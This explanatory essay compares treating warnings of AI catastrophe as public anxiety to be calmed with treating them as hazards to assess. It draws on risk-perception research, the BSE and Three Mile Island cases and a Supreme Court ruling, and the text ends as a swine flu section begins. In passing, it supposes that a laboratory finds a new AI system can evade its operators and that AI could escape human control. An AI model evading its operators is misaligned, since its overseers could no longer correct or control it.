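# Whether institutions treat AI catastrophe as a public fear or as a hazard to assess

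## What is the difference between calming a fear and assessing a hazard?

Governments, regulators and companies receive many warnings that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. They can treat such a warning as a sign of public fear, which they try to measure and reduce, or as a claim about the world, which they try to investigate and, where possible, quantify. Officials faced the same choice in earlier disputes over nuclear power, chemicals and food. The choice affects which studies an institution pays for, what would change its policy and whose testimony it hears.

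A warning from September 2026 is one example. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned after three years at the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost everything.) The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the competitive pressure around it, though not fake, and argued that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

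Suppose that a technology minister somewhere has to answer him. Both of the following replies are invented.

In the reassuring reply, the minister says she understands why people find such remarks frightening. She points to existing rules and announces an information campaign, with a spring survey to check whether public confidence has recovered.

In the inquiring reply, the minister says she does not know whether Coxon is right. She gives a government laboratory six months to report on which parts of the warning are testable, and calls for evidence from company staff and outside critics. She also names in advance two findings that would lead her to restrict the most capable systems.

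The inquiring reply has a rough real-life parallel. About a week after the resignation, Koopman (2026) reported in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* that the UK parliament had invited Coxon to give evidence.

### The vocabulary of risk

Specialists have never settled on one set of definitions. *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) calls agreement on a single set "not realistic" and lists seven acceptable definitions of risk alone. The ordinary meanings are close enough to work with, though, and a pond in a town park that freezes most winters can illustrate all of them.

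A *hazard* is something that could cause harm, whether or not anyone fears it. At the pond, the hazard is thin ice over deep water. *Exposure* is contact with the hazard, which here means how many children step onto the ice and how often. *Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The US National Research Council's *Understanding Hazards and Risks* (1989) illustrates the difference between hazard and risk with two stretches of coast. One has a severe hurricane every 20 years, and the other has an equally severe one every 200 years. The hazard is the same in both places, but the second has a tenth of the risk.

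One of the measures that Aven and colleagues list multiplies three quantities:

risk = P(hazard occurs) × P(exposure, given the hazard) × expected damage, given both

In this made-up example, the ice on the pond has a 1 in 10 chance of being thin on any winter day. On a thin-ice day, there is a 1 in 50 chance that a child walks on it, and a child who does so has a 1 in 5 chance of dying. Multiplying these gives an expected 1/2,500 of a death per day, or 0.036 over a 90-day winter, which is about one death every 28 winters.

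Aven and colleagues caution that no such figure is the risk itself. They write that expected losses are informative only for large populations and for an individual's own risk, which makes them a poor fit for an event like human extinction that could happen only once. The town could estimate the probability of thin ice by counting thin-ice days over many winters, but nobody can count extinctions, so Hubinger's 10% has to be a *subjective probability*, a degree of belief. In the glossary's example, someone who gives an event a 10% chance is as unsure of it as of drawing a red ball from an urn in which one ball in ten is red.

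*Risk assessment* means finding such numbers and working out how far to trust them. The park officer drills test holes, counts footprints and looks up past accidents. The National Research Council would also have her ask who bears most of the exposure, whether some people are especially vulnerable, whether those exposed could protect themselves and at what cost, and how weak the data are.

*Risk management* is deciding what to do and doing it. A fence that cuts the chance of a child walking onto thin ice from 1 in 50 to 1 in 500 makes the risk ten times smaller but leaves the hazard unchanged. Draining the pond removes the hazard, but it also means nobody can skate there. The Council insists on counting such losses because people choose between options, each with its own benefits and sometimes new dangers, rather than between risks alone. For example, chlorine rid American drinking water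 of typhoid but also produced small amounts of chemicals that cause cancer.

*Risk perception* is how people judge a danger, including what they feel about it. The term covers anyone's judgement, so the park officer has a perception of the pond's danger just as parents do. *Risk communication* is the exchange of information about a risk among officials, specialists and everyone else. Examples include a sign giving the morning's ice thickness and a parent telling the officer about cracks near the inlet.

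Official documents define risk assessment and risk management differently. The National Research Council separates assessment, a technical activity, from management, which involves making decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, includes identifying and evaluating risks in risk management. The British product-safety office, OPSS, defines risk management only as eliminating, controlling or mitigating risk. A government that says it is "managing AI risk" may therefore have assessed a great deal or nothing.

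### What "catastrophe" covers

The term "AI catastrophe" covers three kinds of event. The first is mass-casualty misuse, in which people use AI to kill on a large scale, for instance by getting help with a biological weapon. The second is loss of human control, which Bengio and colleagues define as a scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The third is human extinction, which Coxon and Hubinger warned about.

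Misuse and loss of control are ways things could go wrong, while extinction is a degree of harm that either might reach. A system could escape control without killing anyone. The evidence for each also differs. Tests already exist for the risk that AI helps people make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. No comparable test exists for extinction. If an official speaks of "AI risk" without saying which of these she means, it is hard to agree or disagree with her.

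### Four questions that separate the two framings

In the *anxiety framing*, a worry is a state of the public mind to measure and reduce, while in the *hazard framing* it is a claim about the world to investigate and, where possible, estimate. Officials mix the two vocabularies freely, so an institution's actions are a more reliable guide to its framing than its language. Four questions about those actions are usually enough to identify which framing it is using.

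| Question | Anxiety framing | Hazard framing |
|---|---|---|
| What do researchers study? | What people fear, how strongly, and what feeds the fear | What could cause harm, by which steps, how probably and how badly |
| What counts as success? | People worry less, or trust the institution more | The danger shrinks, or knowledge of it improves |
| What evidence would change the policy? | A movement in polls, complaints or behaviour | A test result, an incident or an argument that moves the estimate |
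| Whom does the institution ask? | Pollsters, psychologists, communication staff, samples of the public | Engineers, forecasters, insiders, critics, people exposed to the danger |

A minister who tries to reassure the public is measuring its confidence. If confidence recovers only because the news has moved on, her plan will look successful in the spring survey, although nobody has learned anything about AI. If a laboratory finds in the meantime that a new system can evade its operators, her plan would not detect this until the public heard about it and became alarmed again. She consults survey respondents, who can tell her how they feel, but most of them cannot tell her whether Coxon is right.

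By contrast, the minister who opens an inquiry has no plan for the harm that fear itself does. Her laboratory studies the systems themselves, work that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists among its priorities as "loss-of-control risk assessment". She could receive an excellent report concluding that the danger is small, consider the job done, and leave millions of people as frightened as before.

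Of the four questions, the one about evidence is the hardest to answer just for show. The National Research Council suggests asking whether the decision would change if the estimate were wrong by a factor of 2, 10 or 100. If the minister would act the same way whether the chance of extinction were 10%, 1% or 0.01%, her inquiry is not guiding her policy and has become a way of calming people. Its main effect may be to show the public that somebody is looking into the matter. The two findings she named in advance count against this reading.

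A reassuring statement can also come from assessing a hazard. "The ice is twenty centimetres thick this morning and the pond is open" is soothing, but it is based on a measurement made by drilling into the ice. Tone is therefore a poor guide to whether an institution is treating AI catastrophe as a public fear or as a hazard to assess.

### Dismissal

The reassuring minister never said that Coxon was wrong. That would have been a third position, *dismissal*, which means saying that a danger is not real. Dismissal sounds like reassurance and often accompanies it, but it is a claim about the hazard. Saying "this will not happen" puts the probability at or near zero, and that needs evidence just as a claim of 10% does.

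Two remarks by President Trump in September 2026 show the difference. Asked whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction, he answered "No, I don't have any" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). Taken literally, that answer describes his own state of mind. A few days later, he called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" and told an audience that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). This second remark is a forecast, so one can ask what evidence supports it.

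Such a forecast could be well founded if someone showed that the systems lack a necessary ability or that existing safeguards would stop them. A lack of proof of harm is not enough. In 1984 a National Research Council panel examined the testing record of 675 randomly chosen substances and concluded that most of the tens of thousands of chemicals in American industrial use had never had toxicity studies. For those chemicals, "no evidence of harm" was true but uninformative. The word "safe" can also mislead. Aven and colleagues define it as "without unacceptable risk", so an official who calls a system safe has both estimated the risk and decided, on other people's behalf, how much risk is acceptable.

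People who give the warning need evidence just as much as those who dismiss it. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate. He knows the systems from his work, but he has no record of past cases to count from. An investigator may end up agreeing with someone who dismisses the warning. That person's mistake, if there was one, was to state a conclusion before anyone had investigated.

### Using both framings at once

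An institution can use both framings, and many do. The town can drill the ice every morning and also ask parents what worries them. Asking about worries systematically, alongside a risk assessment, is called a *concern assessment*. It can improve the risk assessment, since the parents may have noticed cracks in the ice.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* is almost entirely hazard assessment, covering AI capabilities, routes to harm and the quality of the evidence. But in one of its forewords the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, writes that the effort will "build trust, enable adoption", both of which are changes in how people regard AI. Assessing the hazard and building trust are compatible as long as the findings are comforting, or at least bearable, but they can conflict when the findings are bad. An institution then has a reason to delay publication or soften the wording if it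 measures its success by public trust, and a reason to publish if it measures success by knowledge of the danger.

There is also a reasonable argument for considering fear when assessing a hazard. Aven and colleagues list "panic communication" as a hazard, alongside explosions and pathogens, because information can set off harmful behaviour. Feelings also affect people's exposure to hazards. If a leaflet persuades parents not to worry about a frozen pond, more children may walk on the ice, even though it is no safer. Frightened parents keep their children at home, which lowers the risk even if the pond has no fence.

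Even so, the strength of a fear does not measure the danger. Parents may panic about thin ice with good reason, but they may panic just as much about ice that would carry a lorry, perhaps because a child drowned in another town last week. When snow hides a thin patch, families may skate over it happily. Fear responds to many things besides the size of a risk, including unfairness and lack of control, which the risk consultant Peter Sandman groups under the name *outrage*. Fear is not confined to the public either. Lynch (2026), in *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*, reported in December that Narayan himself had suggested he was worried.

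Whether a fear was justified depends on what people could have known at the time, not on what happened later. A child who crosses thin ice without falling through has not shown that the ice was safe. Similarly, ten years without a catastrophe would not by themselves prove Hubinger's estimate wrong, since anyone who puts the chance of disaster at a little over one in ten thinks it probably won't happen.

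## What has risk research found about fear, danger and reassurance?

How much people fear something is a poor guide to how many people it kills. Psychologists have been measuring this mismatch since the 1970s, when they began by asking how much danger a society will accept from a new technology. The American engineer Chauncey Starr had proposed answering this from economic data, reasoning that the risks people already live with, compared with the benefits they get, show what trade-off they find acceptable. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) instead asked people directly, in *How safe is safe enough?*

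### Thirty dangers and two factors

The volunteers were 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation. They judged 30 activities and technologies, among them nuclear power, smoking, handguns, X-rays and swimming. They gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion. They also judged the benefits of each item and how much risk would be acceptable. Their answers cast doubt on Starr's shortcut. Ratings of existing risk had little systematic relation to ratings of benefit, and the volunteers generally thought the current risks were too high, so people evidently live with risks they don't accept.

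The study also used nine scales to describe each risk. Five covered whether people take it on voluntarily, whether it kills at once or years later, how well those exposed understand it, how well scientists understand it, and whether a careful person can control it. The other four covered whether it is new, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it, and how likely death is if something goes wrong.

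Ratings on some of these scales rose and fell together. For example, people usually thought that a technology they dreaded could also kill many at once. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, combines scales that move together into a single score. In *How safe is safe enough?*, two such scores captured most of the variation in the nine scales. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) gives the version that later researchers have mostly used. *Dread risk* combines lack of control, a feeling of dread, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair split of risks and benefits. *Unknown risk* reflects how new, hard to observe and poorly understood a hazard is, and how slowly its harm appears. The higher a hazard scored on dread risk, the riskier lay people judged it and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

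The volunteers rated nuclear power at or near the bad end of every scale. They saw X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, as more voluntary, more familiar and much less dreadful. In rankings Slovic printed in 1987, League members and college students both put nuclear power first of the 30 for overall risk. Members of a business and professional club put it eighth. Fifteen risk specialists put it 20th, below swimming. They ranked X-rays seventh, while the League members ranked them 22nd.

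When the psychologists asked how many people nuclear power kills in an average year, League members gave it the lowest figure on the list, so an inflated estimate of annual deaths doesn't seem to explain their ranking. For a disastrous year, many of them answered ten thousand or more. The specialists' rankings followed annual deaths closely, while the League members seem to have been weighing a small chance of an enormous loss, which a count of deaths in ordinary years leaves out.

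The groups were small, and the League members were more politically engaged than most Americans. The two factors also come from averages across people, so they describe how hazards differ but explain much less about why one person is more frightened than another.

### Where AI catastrophe would fall

The wording of the same scales suggests how people would rate AI catastrophe, though only a survey could confirm it. Extinction would score near the maximum for dread, because it would kill everyone and almost nobody has agreed to run the risk. Loss of human control would, by definition, get the worst score on one of the scales. Both would also score high on unknown risk, because they are new, nobody has observed them, and researchers disagree about how they would happen. A biological attack planned with AI's help would be just as dreadful but somewhat more familiar, because people know what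 an epidemic is. These ratings would place AI catastrophe high on both dread and unknown risk, where nuclear power was in the 1970s, with extinction perhaps higher still.

A chatbot on a phone belongs near the opposite corner, because it is familiar and people choose to use it and can close it. When a minister says "AI", her listeners may be thinking of the chatbot or the catastrophe, so she can't infer much about how people regard the catastrophe from a poll showing that they are comfortable with chatbots.

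Hazards that people rate as both dreaded and unknown are likely to attract strong demand for regulation, whatever the true probability of disaster. Several of the scales used to measure dread record features of the hazard itself, so a high rating doesn't show that the fear is inflated. An event that killed everyone, for example, would be catastrophic however people felt about it.

There is also no expert ranking to compare this fear with. Researchers could identify a gap between lay people and experts on motor vehicles or smoking because they had death counts. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein pointed out that even plentiful statistics need human judgement to interpret them, and that some hazards, such as nuclear power and gene-splicing research, were too new for assessors to rely on such statistics at all. AI extinction would rank last by annual deaths so far, as the atomic bomb would have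 in 1944.

### Hazard plus outrage

Peter Sandman spent decades advising companies and agencies whose specialists and neighbours disagreed about what was dangerous. His book *Responding to Community Outrage* (1993) reports that ranking hazards by expected deaths per year and ranking them by how much they upset people produces two lists that correlate at about 0.2, so one ranking accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. The figure is his rounded summary of other people's research, and the book has no footnotes, but the low correlation is consistent with a 1987 study he cites by the US Environmental Protection Agency. The agency ranked the risks it regulated by their effects on health, on ecosystems and on the economy, and by public concern, and found little agreement among the four rankings.

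Sandman's response was to redefine the word:

risk = hazard + outrage

By "hazard" he means what most specialists call risk, which in the park pond example is the expected number of deaths on the ice rather than the ice itself. "Outrage" is everything else that upsets people, and he divides it into twelve questions, including whether people chose the risk and whether they can trust whoever is responsible. He illustrates the question of choice with a skier. Someone who decides to ski down a mountain is on holiday, but if strangers drag that person from bed and push them down the same slope, it is an assault, even though the slide is identical.

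The plus sign in Sandman's formula can't be taken literally, because deaths per year and degrees of anger have no common unit. For technical readers, Sandman writes R = f(H,O), meaning only that risk depends on both hazard and outrage. Gruetzmacher (2024), in *Revisiting the Sandman Outrage Model*, explains that Sandman chose addition because lay readers would find it easier, but prefers multiplication, so that each part magnifies the other. Read literally, multiplication would mean that nobody could be upset about something wholly harmless. Neither version can be used for calculation. The formula is meant to stop specialists from treating whatever their hazard estimates leave out as a mistake.

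Sandman's advice depends on the levels of hazard and outrage. When the hazard is high but people are calm, he recommends "precaution advocacy", which means alarming them enough to install a smoke detector or test the cellar for radon, a radioactive gas. When the hazard is low but people are furious, he recommends "outrage management". *Does Outrage Management Belong in the Public Engagement Toolkit?* (Sandman, 2025) lists its methods as apologising for past misconduct, admitting current problems, sharing control, accepting outside accountability and crediting critics for the improvements they forced. The list does not include telling people to calm down. When both levels are high, he recommends helping frightened people cope, and when both are middling, an ordinary conversation is enough.

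This advice rests on Sandman's claim that people mostly think something is dangerous because they are upset about it, and only sometimes get upset because they think it is dangerous. In the 1993 book, he supports this with a thought experiment. A scientist persuades an audience that broccoli causes more cancer than dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and a second speaker asks which of the two the government should regulate. The audience still says dioxin, so Sandman concludes that a mistaken belief about cancer was not the real source of their concern. However, he supplies the audience's answer himself rather than reporting what a real audience said.

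Sandman acknowledges that lowering people's outrage therefore lowers their estimate of the danger "regardless of whether the organization is right or wrong" about it. He says that a consultant shouldn't calm people unless the hazard really is smaller than the outrage, and he disclaims any expertise in measuring hazards. The reassuring minister therefore can't learn from him whether reassurance is appropriate. She needs an assessment of the hazard first, and people are still arguing about that assessment for AI catastrophe. Interests can also take the place of an assessment. Sandman notes that an activist who needs an issue, or a regulator who needs a victory, may want high outrage over a low hazard.

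He offers two safeguards against abuse. The first is that calmer people will look at the evidence and, if the hazard is unacceptable, discover that they were right to be upset. The second is that a very high hazard overrides everything else, because nobody needs persuading when people are dying in the streets. Both are reasonable for a chemical plant but weaker for an AI catastrophe, whose first unmistakable sign might come too late and whose evidence is technical and partly held inside the companies.

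Some of his recommendations would make sense at any level of danger. Jacob Coxon's complaint that private companies should not be making this decision alone is about control, so giving outsiders a real say would address part of it even if the chance of extinction turned out to be tiny.

### Risk as feelings

Economists and psychologists used to treat fear as a by-product of choice. In their models, a person judges how good or bad each outcome would be and how likely it is, combines the two and acts. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*, reviewed evidence from several branches of psychology and proposed that fear, worry and dread also affect behaviour directly. Feelings and judgements influence each other, but judgement depends on probability and severity, while feeling also depends on how vivid and immediate a danger is and responds differently to probability. When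 the two conflict, feeling often determines what people do. Drivers brake in a skid even when they know they shouldn't, and people with phobias often say there is little to fear but stay at home anyway.

The hypothesis that feeling can overrule judgement applies equally to alarm and calm about AI, though an institution may apply it only to alarm. Loewenstein and colleagues observe that many people are terrified of plane crashes but feel little fear of car accidents, which are more likely. An abstract danger that brings no images to mind might cause little fear for the same reason. Someone could accept Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% and not feel afraid.

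The same review also describes evidence that feelings supply something deliberate reasoning can miss. The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues studied patients whose brain abnormalities blocked bodily emotional reactions but left their reasoning nearly intact. These patients became markedly worse at making risky decisions. In other experiments, people made worse choices after researchers had them list pros and cons.

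In 1993, Holtgrave and Weber tried to predict how risky people found various financial, health and safety risks. A model using only probabilities and outcomes did worse than one that added the dread scales. How an institution should respond depends partly on whether what those scales add is bias. Gruetzmacher sorts Sandman's twelve questions and finds that only six, such as familiarity and memorability, fit that label. Four are about values: consent, control, fairness and moral relevance. A skier pushed down a mountain, for example, can judge the slope correctly and still be angry that nobody asked her. The last two questions are about trust.

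Sandman describes how such grievances get lost. A resident objects to an incinerator because the company planned it in secret and ignored her calls. Only a threat to health is legal grounds for stopping it, so she argues that it will make her family ill, and eventually she believes it. The company then shows that the health risk is minimal and can't understand why she is angrier than before. An inquiry into AI could repeat this mistake if it tested only the probability in a warning and ignored the objection to who is taking the gamble.

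Resentment at being put at risk without consent is a sound reason to demand a say, but it is not evidence about the odds of harm, which would be the same if everyone had agreed.

### What frightening messages do

Governments often deliberately frighten people about risks such as smoking and drink-driving, and researchers have tested such messages for decades. Most of this evidence concerns health and safety, although some researchers have begun to test messages about AI. The largest synthesis, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), covers 127 of the 430 articles screened, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants in total. Every included study was an experiment in which one group saw a message designed to frighten and a comparison group saw a milder message, a neutral one or none. The researchers then compared the groups' attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

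The average effect was d = 0.29. The statistic d is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely people vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.29 means that the average person who saw the frightening message moved further in the intended direction than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was modest but consistent. It was larger when the message stressed that the harm was severe and that the reader was personally susceptible, and when the recommended action had to be done only once, such as getting a vaccination. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear appeals reliably backfired, and the most frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones. These findings do not support an official's claim that a candid warning about AI will make people stop listening.

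Individual experiments varied a great deal around that average, and one important difference was whether the message assured people they could do something effective. In an experiment by Wong and Cappella (2009) that the synthesis includes, a threatening message had no effect when it offered little such assurance (d = −0.01) and a large effect when it offered a lot (d = 0.81). Across all the studies, messages without that assurance still worked, but less well. In Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), Dolores Albarracín, who co-wrote the synthesis, advises against relying on fear alone and recommends teaching people the skills they need to change.

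Much of this applies poorly to AI catastrophe. The participants were on average 23 years old, and the messages mostly concerned things they could do for themselves, such as using sunscreen or seeing a dentist. Individuals have no comparable way to protect themselves from a loss of control over AI. They can vote, protest or write to a representative, but people dispute whether any of those would reduce the danger. A warning about extinction is therefore likely to lack what made other warnings stronger, an effective action to recommend. Only 71 of the 248 samples included a direct measure of fear, so the synthesis shows the effect of frightening content but not how much of that effect came from fear.

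The synthesis also measures persuasion, not whether the warnings were true. For example, Smart and Fejer (1974), one of the experiments it includes, gave people frightening messages about drugs. Messages about marijuana barely changed the intentions of users (d = −0.17) or non-users (d = −0.05). A message about a drug the researchers had made up had an effect of 1.66, one of the largest in the synthesis. A single old experiment is weak evidence, but this is the closest this literature comes to studying an unprecedented hazard. People with no experience of the danger had little except the message to go on. If the same holds for AI catastrophe, official warnings and official reassurance could both be unusually powerful, so an institution has even more reason to find out which is warranted before it issues either.

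These experiments cover only risk communication meant to alarm people. Sandman's recommendations for calming people rest mainly on his consulting experience and his reading of the research.

### Admitting uncertainty

The inquiring minister began by saying that she did not know whether Coxon was right. Officials often avoid such admissions for fear of losing the public's trust. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether that fear was justified. They ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people. Participants read a fact on a subject such as unemployment, migration or global warming. Some saw only a number, some saw the number with a range, and some saw a verbal statement that the true figure might be higher or lower.

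Readers noticed the uncertainty in the number. Their trust in the number and in whoever had produced it fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a range. This suggests that officials who admit uncertainty lose a little trust, and less if they can be precise about what they don't know.

Estimates of extinction risk differ from unemployment figures, which statisticians produce by a settled method and with a narrow range. Readers may take a range of "between 0.01% and 10%" for AI catastrophe to mean that the experts have no idea. The experiments did not test a range that wide, but they do undercut the general excuse that the public can't bear to hear about uncertainty. An official who still wants to use that excuse for AI would need her own evidence.

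### What communicators learn, and in what order

In *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (1995), Fischhoff, one of the psychologists behind the 1978 study, described the stages by which organisations learn to communicate about risk, each beginning with a hopeful "all we have to do". Specialists first believe that they only have to get the numbers right. When that doesn't settle the matter, they tell people the numbers, and then explain what the numbers mean. Next they show people that they have accepted similar risks before, and then that the risk is a good deal for them. After that they try treating people nicely, and eventually they make them partners. In the final stage they do all of these things together, since each new step adds to the earlier ones without replacing them.

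The middle stages rest on the assumption, often called the deficit model, that people worry because they lack information that experts have. Sandman bluntly rejects this, saying that no slide show will send 300 angry citizens home from a school gymnasium, though he still wants the charts to be legible. Fischhoff similarly argues that a respectful process can't make up for bad numbers, and that people who become partners need good numbers more than anyone.

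Fischhoff drew his stages from hazards for which specialists could at least begin the first stage, getting the numbers right. Engineers had failure rates for reactor parts, and toxicologists had animal tests. An official can also begin there with AI-assisted biological weapons, but for extinction she has only personal estimates like Hubinger's. If she goes straight to explaining why people need not worry, or to inviting them to a friendly meeting, she will have skipped the first stage. Partnership may have to come earlier than it did for chemicals, because the people affected have a stronger claim to help decide what to do when the numbers are this weak.

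## What do earlier scares and disasters show?

Officials have underestimated some feared dangers and overestimated others. In Britain, they spent years reassuring people about a cattle disease that later killed some of them. In the United States, they vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, harmed people mainly by frightening them. Governments commissioned reports on all three cases, which record what officials believed at the time and how things turned out.

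### BSE in Britain

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle. British vets first identified it in 1986. The BSE Inquiry, led by the judge Lord Phillips, later traced the epidemic to feeding cattle protein recycled from other animals (*Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry*, 2000).

At first nobody knew whether people could catch the disease from beef. In April 1988 the government asked a working party led by the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood to advise on the implications for animals and humans. Hansard, the official record of Parliament, shows that ministers banned the suspect feed that July, before the working party had recommended anything.

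Southwood and his colleagues reported in February 1989 that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but that the implications would be extremely serious if they were wrong. They were optimistic partly because people had lived alongside scrapie, a similar disease of sheep, for centuries without any sign of catching it.

The government's regulations took account of both. In 1989 it banned cattle brains, spinal cords and some other organs from human food in case the disease could spread to people. But its public statements emphasized the low probability. Officials repeatedly said that beef was safe to eat, and the BSE Inquiry found that some of these statements left out an important condition, that beef was safe only if the food industry followed the new rules. People got the impression that BSE could not infect humans.

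Evidence that BSE could infect humans then grew stronger. In 1990, for example, vets found a similar disease in a domestic cat, although cats were not known to catch scrapie. The government did not hide such findings, but according to the inquiry it never told the public that they made human infection look more likely.

On 20 March 1996 ministers announced that ten young people had a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, probably from exposure to BSE. By October 2000 more than 80 people were dead or thought to be dying, most of them young. More than 170,000 cattle had died of BSE or been destroyed because of it, and many more had been slaughtered as a precaution.

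The BSE Inquiry, led by Lord Phillips, found that the government had not lied and that the agriculture ministry had not set out to favour farmers over consumers. Officials believed the risk was remote, so they were "preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction". The inquiry called the resulting campaign of reassurance a mistake.

The campaign damaged public trust. When the announcement came, people felt betrayed and became less willing to believe the government about other risks. The campaign also kept the possibility that BSE could infect humans from both the public and the people who had to carry out and enforce the precautions. A slaughterhouse worker who has heard that beef is perfectly safe has little reason to remove every scrap of spinal cord. The inquiry found that officials applied the safeguards less rigorously because of the widespread belief that BSE did not threaten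 human life. This probably increased people's exposure to BSE, though it would be very hard to say how many infections resulted.

The government therefore used both framings at once. It assessed the hazard and also managed the public's feelings about it, and managing those feelings got in the way of the assessment. Similarly, a minister who tells the public that a dangerous AI system is safe because of its safeguards may lead the engineers who maintain those safeguards to think their work matters less than it does.

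None of this proves that Southwood's estimate was unreasonable, and his group said clearly what would follow if it was wrong. Candour would also have had drawbacks. If ministers had publicised the remote possibility of infection in 1989, many people would probably have stopped eating beef, and if no human cases had ever appeared, farmers would have lost income over a danger that did not exist. The inquiry's criticism concerns what officials did with the provisional judgement after they received it.

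### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 the TMI-2 reactor at the Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg had a serious accident. Three hours in, as much as two-thirds of its 12-foot core may have been above the cooling water, according to evidence from the official investigation quoted in Physics Today. Pennsylvania's governor advised everyone within ten miles to stay indoors, and pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. Officials considered evacuating almost a third of a million people. They never gave the order, but many families left anyway.

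President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* concluded that the plant had contained most of the radiation despite serious damage, and that the amount released would have a negligible effect on anyone's physical health. It found that the main health effect was mental stress.

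The finding about radiation was an estimate. Some instruments for measuring the release had been inadequate, especially early on, but the Kemeny Commission thought its staff could still calculate the doses. Nobody knew directly how doses of a few rems (a unit of radiation dose) or less affect people, so the staff extrapolated from the known effects of higher doses. The commissioners thought it entirely possible that no extra person would die of cancer. Several later studies of cancer among residents have supported that view.

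The commission set up a separate task group on behavioural effects to study the stress. The distress it found was immediate and short-lived. *Effects of the accident at Three Mile Island on the mental health* reports that this distress was greatest among people living within five miles of the plant, families with preschool children and plant workers. The commission thus assessed both a physical hazard and people's reactions to it, and reported both as effects on health.

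The residents' fear had a real basis. The reactor was badly damaged, and nobody outside the plant could have known that it would hold. Some of the most distressed people were parents of small children, and the governor had just responded to the emergency by advising that small children nearby should leave.

The Kemeny Commission was more critical of complacency inside the industry. Nuclear plants had run for years without any evidence that they had hurt a member of the public, and the belief that they were safe enough had become a conviction. The commissioners thought this helped explain why people had not taken steps that could have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. They wanted the industry and its regulators to assume that nuclear power is potentially dangerous. On this account, the operators' complacency led to the accident, and better attention to the hazard would have prevented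 both the accident and its main harm, the worry it caused people living nearby.

For AI, Three Mile Island supports the view that fear is itself a harm, since an institution that counted only deaths would have recorded almost nothing there. It gives much less support to the idea that reassurance is the remedy, because the distress began with a real failure of equipment and management.

### Does the law count fear as an effect?

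A dispute over restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island took the question of fear to the US Supreme Court. The reactor, TMI-1, was shut for refuelling on the day of the accident at the plant's other reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered the owner, Metropolitan Edison, to keep TMI-1 shut until the agency decided whether it was safe to run. A residents' group called People Against Nuclear Energy (PANE) argued that restarting it would damage their psychological health, even if nothing went wrong.

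The group relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their major decisions. The NRC had refused to consider psychological stress, but in 1982 a federal appeals court ruled that it must. According to the summary in Environmental Law Reporter's *People Against Nuclear Energy v. NRC*, the court reasoned that the act entitles psychological health to the same recognition as other aspects of health.

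In *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. PANE* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Justice William Rehnquist, who wrote the opinion, described the residents' claim as a chain of causes in which restarting the reactor would create a risk of another accident, the residents would perceive the risk, and their perception would make them ill. NEPA covers an effect only if it has a reasonably close causal relationship to a change in the physical environment. Because a risk is by definition something that has not yet happened in the physical world, the Court held that illness caused by perceiving a risk was too far removed from any physical change for NEPA to cover.

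The Court still accepted that psychological injuries can fall under the act. For instance, if a reactor vented steam loudly every night and the neighbours became ill from lack of sleep, the noise would be a physical change and the illness a close result of it. In a separate opinion, Justice William Brennan similarly distinguished injuries caused by directly sensing a change in the environment from those caused by perceiving a risk. The Court also distinguished the effects of worrying about an accident from the effects of an accident itself. The NRC had already studied what various accidents at TMI-1 could do, and the ruling did not excuse it from that work.

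The Court's reasoning was partly practical. If agencies had to investigate every illness that people attributed to a perceived risk, they would need psychiatric expertise that had little to do with their main work, and they might have less to spend on protecting the environment. The Court also doubted that agencies could distinguish stress caused by a risk from stress caused by strongly disliking a policy. The concern about spending is fair, although the Kemeny Commission had managed to study both the public's fear and the hazard.

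Dougherty (1983), who argued that the history of NEPA gives health the highest priority, found no serious fault with the ruling's result but thought the opinion left several questions open. The ruling settles only what one American statute requires, so an agency that wants to study the public's fears may still do so.

### The 1976 swine flu campaign

Early in 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught an influenza virus that resembled the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. American health officials feared a repeat of that disaster, and the government set out to vaccinate nearly the whole population before the next winter.

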